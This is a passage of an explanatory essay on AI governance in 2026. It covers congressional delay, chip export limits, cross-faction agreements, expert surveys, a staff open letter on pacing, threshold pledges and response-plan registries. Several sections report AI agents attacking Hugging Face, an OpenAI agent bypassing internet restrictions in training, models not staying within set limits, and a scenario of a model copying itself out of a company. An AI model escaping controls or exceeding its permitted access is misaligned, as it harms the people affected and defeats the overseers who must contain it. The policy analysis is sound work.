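Democrats had a stronger reason to delay. Semafor reported in June that many of them would rather wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the bill. Asked whether Congress could pass something in 2026, Cantwell answered, "It's June." She also stood to gain personally. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted that a Democratic majority could make her chair of the Commerce Committee again.

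Republicans had done the same two years earlier. Schumer said that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of 2024, but Senate Republicans abandoned more than a year of work after winning that year's election, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). A party that expects to gain power in the next election has a reason to wait, and that situation can arise every two years.

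Waiting made sense only if a better law was likely enough to follow. As an invented example, suppose a Democrat values a light federal law at 4 and a strong one at 10, compared with no federal law. They see an 80% chance of winning Congress and, if they win, a 30% chance that Trump would sign the strong law. If passing the light law now would rule out the strong one later, waiting is worth 80% × 30% × 10 = 2.4, so they should take the light law. But if the light law would also cancel state laws they value at 2, it is worth only 4 − 2 = 2, and they should wait.

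In this example the Democrat accepts the danger and prefers a light law without preemption to waiting, but would rather wait than accept one with preemption. Some real Democrats may be in this position, though not those who thought a light law worthless anyway. Their party will control the agenda from January 2027, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so a stronger bill may still not become law.

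A more general explanation is that Congress seldom regulates technology companies. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) mentions a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety that has repeatedly stalled and a 2024 Senate report on AI that led to little. It also describes how the two parties acted together in the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, despite plenty of disagreement about what to do. In both cases, the harm had already reached millions of people.

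### Why chip limits moved

Export limits on AI chips made more progress in November than rules on AI models. The limits were not yet law on 1 December, but legislators were trying to add them to the annual defence bill, and both Johnson and Jeffries supported the idea. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese users from renting them remotely.

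A scandal at Nvidia helped. The New York Times reported on 29 October that American intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Huang who had been an executive at one of Nvidia's customers was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the company's board. Government records released while he was gone showed that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped.

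Supporters of chip limits also need to agree on less about AI. Johnson can think that warnings of extinction are overstated and still want to keep advanced chips from China. His main objection to a moratorium, losing ground to China, is an argument for export controls. A legislator who fears superintelligence may vote for the same limits because they make large training runs harder for China.

The defence bill was useful for passing other measures because Congress passes one every year. A president who dislikes one clause has to accept it or reject the whole bill, which makes a veto much harder to justify. Even so, the attempt to pass preemption this way failed in December 2025 because its opponents in both parties were too strong.

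Supporters of chip limits also had several competing bills. Legislators combined provisions from AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act, which they could do because the provisions had a common purpose and did not conflict. Parts of the FRONTIER, Kill Switch and Stop Rogue AI bills would fit together just as well, so having several bills can't be what held back rules on models. The chip bills had the speaker's support and would not have required anyone to give up a state law.

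## Ways to act without agreeing on a remedy

Mike Johnson and people who fear superintelligence could support the same chip limits because neither side had to accept the other's reasons. People who disagree about remedies can also adopt practices that nearly everyone recommends, prepare for a slowdown they may never order, or promise to slow down only if others do. A company can also stop without waiting for anyone to agree.

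### Agreeing on a step but not on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of cooperation an *incompletely theorized agreement*. People agree on what to do in a particular case without settling the principles behind it. For instance, two judges can agree that a defendant should go free, one because of the right to privacy and the other because of how the police behaved. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) credits such agreements with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

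Stix and Maas proposed the method for AI because researchers seemed to have split between those worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about far more capable systems in the future. It suits disagreements that are unlikely to be resolved soon, when both sides urgently need to act on a concern they share. For example, both might want limits on technology that lets a government shape what its citizens believe, some to protect people's independence today and others to stop a future regime from making its values permanent.

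*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that the two groups support many of the same policy proposals, even though one of them thinks the risk of uncontrollable AI is negligible for the foreseeable future. Supporters of some measures may therefore not need to agree on the hazard. For example, a legislator worried about faulty hiring software and one worried about a rogue superintelligence can both vote to require incident reports.

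People who agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about the remedy can act together on steps that both their plans include. Incident reports, for example, are useful both to people who want a pause and to people who want licensing. But no shared step can settle whether developers may publish frontier weights, because a government has to either allow it or forbid it.

Stix and Maas admit that this kind of agreement has drawbacks. It can break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out where it ends, and it can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is agreement on vague principles such as "responsible AI", which discourages people from arguing about their differences and gives them nothing definite to do. They would prefer agreement on something like a certification scheme with named tests. California's SB 53 is specific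 enough to meet that standard because it sets fixed deadlines for reporting incidents.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues looked for measures that most experts already favoured. They invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Fifty-one replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023, mostly from AI companies, universities and civil society. Those who agreed to be named include Stuart Russell, who had just signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and employees of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were still building frontier models.

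On the average statement, 85.2% agreed somewhat or strongly and 4.6% disagreed. Scores could run from −2, if everyone strongly disagreed, to 2, if everyone strongly agreed:

| What companies should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits before deploying powerful models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
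| Keep powerful models closed unless they can show that opening them is safe enough | 1.3 |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 1.1 |
| Treat internal use of models like external deployment | 1.0 |
| Avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.6 |
| Notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 0.4 |

The tests and the outside audits each had 98% support. Only the statement about notifying other labs did not get a majority. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to coordinate pauses around such tests, notes that 93% agreed with pausing if a company finds "sufficiently dangerous capabilities".

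Almost all respondents agreed with this statement about a conditional pause, but it left open which capabilities would be dangerous enough to require one. Someone who thinks frontier models are already too dangerous could agree with it, as could someone who expects no such model for thirty years. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. They also did not specify when companies should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year and others of the last few months before AGI.

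Recommending a practice is also much easier than accepting a law that requires it, because a law needs exact definitions, an agency and penalties. Anthropic had its own written safety policy in 2024 and still objected to a proposal to let California sue companies over inadequate ones. An expert could similarly want every company to commission audits but distrust any agency that would enforce them. The respondents did not have to choose between a particular bill and no bill, so their agreement on audits is weak evidence of how they would vote on one.

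Schuett and colleagues also held a workshop where 21 of the invited experts discussed what was blocking even voluntary best practices. Some obstacles were technical, such as the lack of criteria for judging an audit. Others came from competition and law. Companies might give up profit for safety only if their rivals did too, and a company that disclosed a risk might later have that disclosure used against it in court. Most of these obstacles would remain even if everyone preferred the same remedy.

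Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI researchers have no real procedure for forming a consensus on policy and wants the NeurIPS conference to create one. The procedure would be modelled on the United Nations' climate panel, whose authors discuss the evidence over repeated meetings instead of voting, and record any dissent. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers from around the world at least agreed on what to study, though they acknowledge that developing better tools for managing risk does little by itself to get people to use them.

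### Building the ability to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing frontier AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the world has no means of slowing down together.

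The signers did not specify the tools, but obvious candidates would be ways to check where chips are and what they are used for. In the earlier example, a pause needed a 60% chance of success to be worth attempting, but only about 23% with better inspection. Building such tools could therefore change the minds of people who now expect a pause to backfire.

The letter had 1,224 signatures the next day, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and had grown to 1,324 by a later count from Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3%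 of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both appear in a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. In July both could support the same preparations, even though Coxon resigned in September and Hubinger stayed.

Seventy signers added comments, and their reasons vary a great deal:

| Signer | Reason or reservation |
|---|---|
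| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | The world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban |
| Francesca Surraco, Anthropic | Governments should regulate frontier AI now, with binding rules |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | Progress is not yet dangerously fast, but could become so |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The United States should keep its edge and not slow down while rivals advance |
| Luke Drago, Thinking Machines | Many plans for a pause concentrate power, so people should design a better one early |
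| Danny Sawyer, Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, so any attempt should at least follow careful research |

These people would probably be divided on a bill for an immediate pause. Only about 6% of the signers left comments, so the table can't show how common each reason is.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the letter progress but thought it much too soft. He objected that "address emerging risks" would make some readers think of models that break into other companies, while signers might mean AI replacing humanity. He wanted the signers to ask for the option to stop. Mowshowitz would also have liked stronger wording but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because many people would not have signed a letter that included the word "stop".

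Preparation is useful only if governments carry it out. The incident channel between the United States and China could become one of the tools the signers wanted, though the two governments had arranged their talks before the letter appeared.

### Pledges that take effect only if enough others join

A *threshold pledge* is a promise that binds those who make it only once a stated number of others have joined. Suppose there are five frontier companies. Each one that slows down loses 5 in business but reduces the danger, which is worth 2 to every company, including itself. A company that slows down alone is 3 worse off. If all five slow down, each gains 10 and loses 5, so each is 5 better off. But whatever the others do, each company does better by carrying on, so without an agreement none of them slows down.

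Now suppose they can sign a pledge to slow down that has no effect until enough of them have signed:

| Signatures needed | Companies that slow down | Gain to each of them | Gain to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | – | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | – |

With a threshold of two, nobody signs, because two companies slowing down would each lose 1. With a threshold of three, a company that sees two signatures has a reason to add the third. The remaining two then stay out, since each gets 6 by carrying on and would get only 3 by joining. A threshold of five prevents this, because no company can benefit from the others slowing down without joining, but any one company can then block the agreement by staying out. Meta might well do so, given that Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown.

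Countries negotiating a treaty face the same choice. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China are among those that have not, so the treaty is still not in force.

A threshold pledge can also unite people who disagree about whether a pause would succeed. In the earlier example, someone who saw only a 40% chance of success opposed attempting a pause, because a failed attempt raised the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 30%. Under a pledge that needs every developer, a missing signature would leave the risk at 15%. If there is a 40% chance that everyone signs and keeps to it, which lowers the risk to 5%, and otherwise the pledge never takes effect, the expected risk is:

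40% × 5% + 60% × 15% = 11%

That person should now support the attempt. The calculation assumes that companies keep their word after signing. If reckless developers signed and cheated in secret, the risk would rise back to 30%, so supporters would still need to be more than 60% confident that the signatories would comply.

The legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have asked for something that could take this form. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls on all frontier labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. It does not say what should happen if one lab refuses. The labs would also have to agree on how much to slow down, which may be harder than agreeing on how many must join.

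### When a company stops by itself

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and covered work to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

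Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar step. The company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, some of which had led to break-ins at real organisations, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company paused all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use. It said it would resume when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also dropped a release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits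 set for it.

These pauses needed no vote, treaty or agreement on a remedy. People who support a moratorium and people who support safety-focused labs can both want a company to stop training a model that keeps escaping. The pauses show that leading companies will accept some delay to fix faults in their own systems, even though seven months earlier Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause.

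But a pause at one company cannot slow its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that company leaders increasingly expected to need a slowdown, but that none could risk slowing down alone. According to 9to5Google, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's announcement. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, so outsiders had to trust its judgement.

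### Sharing plans before a crisis

When one company finds a dangerous fault, the others have no agreed way to respond. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that company safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect planning a joint response if prevention fails. The policies' if-then commitments specify when a company should add its own safeguards, but not what its rivals, cloud providers or governments would do. These organisations might not discuss the most important decisions until a crisis.

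Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans, which would work as follows:

1. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself.
2. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
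3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. The participants practise the scenarios and revise their plans.

Participants would not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. A company that puts the chance at 1% and an agency that puts it at 30% can still tell each other what they would do if a model escaped. The registry could start with a few companies or one country, as long as others could connect their procedures to it later.

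Mengesha recognises that organisations might file plans they cannot or will not carry out. The authority could require a deposit that an organisation loses if it fails to act, and could favour companies with good plans when awarding government contracts. Mengesha accepts that nothing can guarantee compliance without enforcement, but thinks it is better to have an imperfect system now than to wait for a perfect one. A bigger problem is that a plan is useless until someone notices the danger, and with OpenAI's agents that took two months.

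### Objections to starting with shared steps

The steps that most people accept may be too weak to matter. Treating internal use of a model as cautiously as a public release was one of the practices in the 2023 survey most relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, but it was also among the least popular. Outside audits before release had almost unanimous support, but they would not have stopped agents that escaped during an internal company test. Still, even a weak step may be better than the status quo, and it need not be the last, since demand for audits continued after SB 53.

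Some critics fear that small steps will use up politicians' attention by letting them feel that they have dealt with AI. The White House Accord could have this effect, because Trump can point to this voluntary agreement when senators ask for a law. Bores and colleagues tried to prevent this by stating that their pacing framework was no substitute for government action. They had already passed laws and were still asking for more, which suggests that legislators don't necessarily lose interest after a first success. Stix and Maas point out that quarrels also use up attention, and that policymakers may start to treat divided experts as competing interest groups.

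People who support the same step can also have incompatible aims. Carroll might want to use verification tools for an indefinite ban, while Moore would insist that the United States keep its lead. They can postpone that argument while engineers work on ways to verify a slowdown, but their disagreement may affect the design. An inspection system for a short slowdown among American companies would be very different from one that had to hold China to a ban for decades.

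The most difficult disagreement may be about when to end a slowdown. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts which risks matter and how best to address them, as a step towards agreeing on when development could continue. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but says the survey might reveal unexpected common ground. It would be better to find these contradictions before a slowdown begins, even if that loses some supporters, because countries that disagree about when it should end may not trust one another from the outset.

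The last objection is that people will keep preparing until it is too late to decide. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, argued in her comment on the July letter that nobody can safely invent a way to pace AI in the middle of a crisis. That is a good reason to build the tools early, but a government with excellent tools could still spend the crucial months arguing about whether to use them.

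Agreeing in advance on a trigger for action would help. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which people had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they were unsure how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes. The same could happen with AI, since nobody knows exactly which capability would make a model uncontrollable. Song warned against arbitrary thresholds, and a poorly chosen one could stop harmless work or miss the danger. Still, governments may find it easier to act on a rough trigger everyone can observe, such as the share of AI research that models do on their own, than to wait until they agree where the danger begins.
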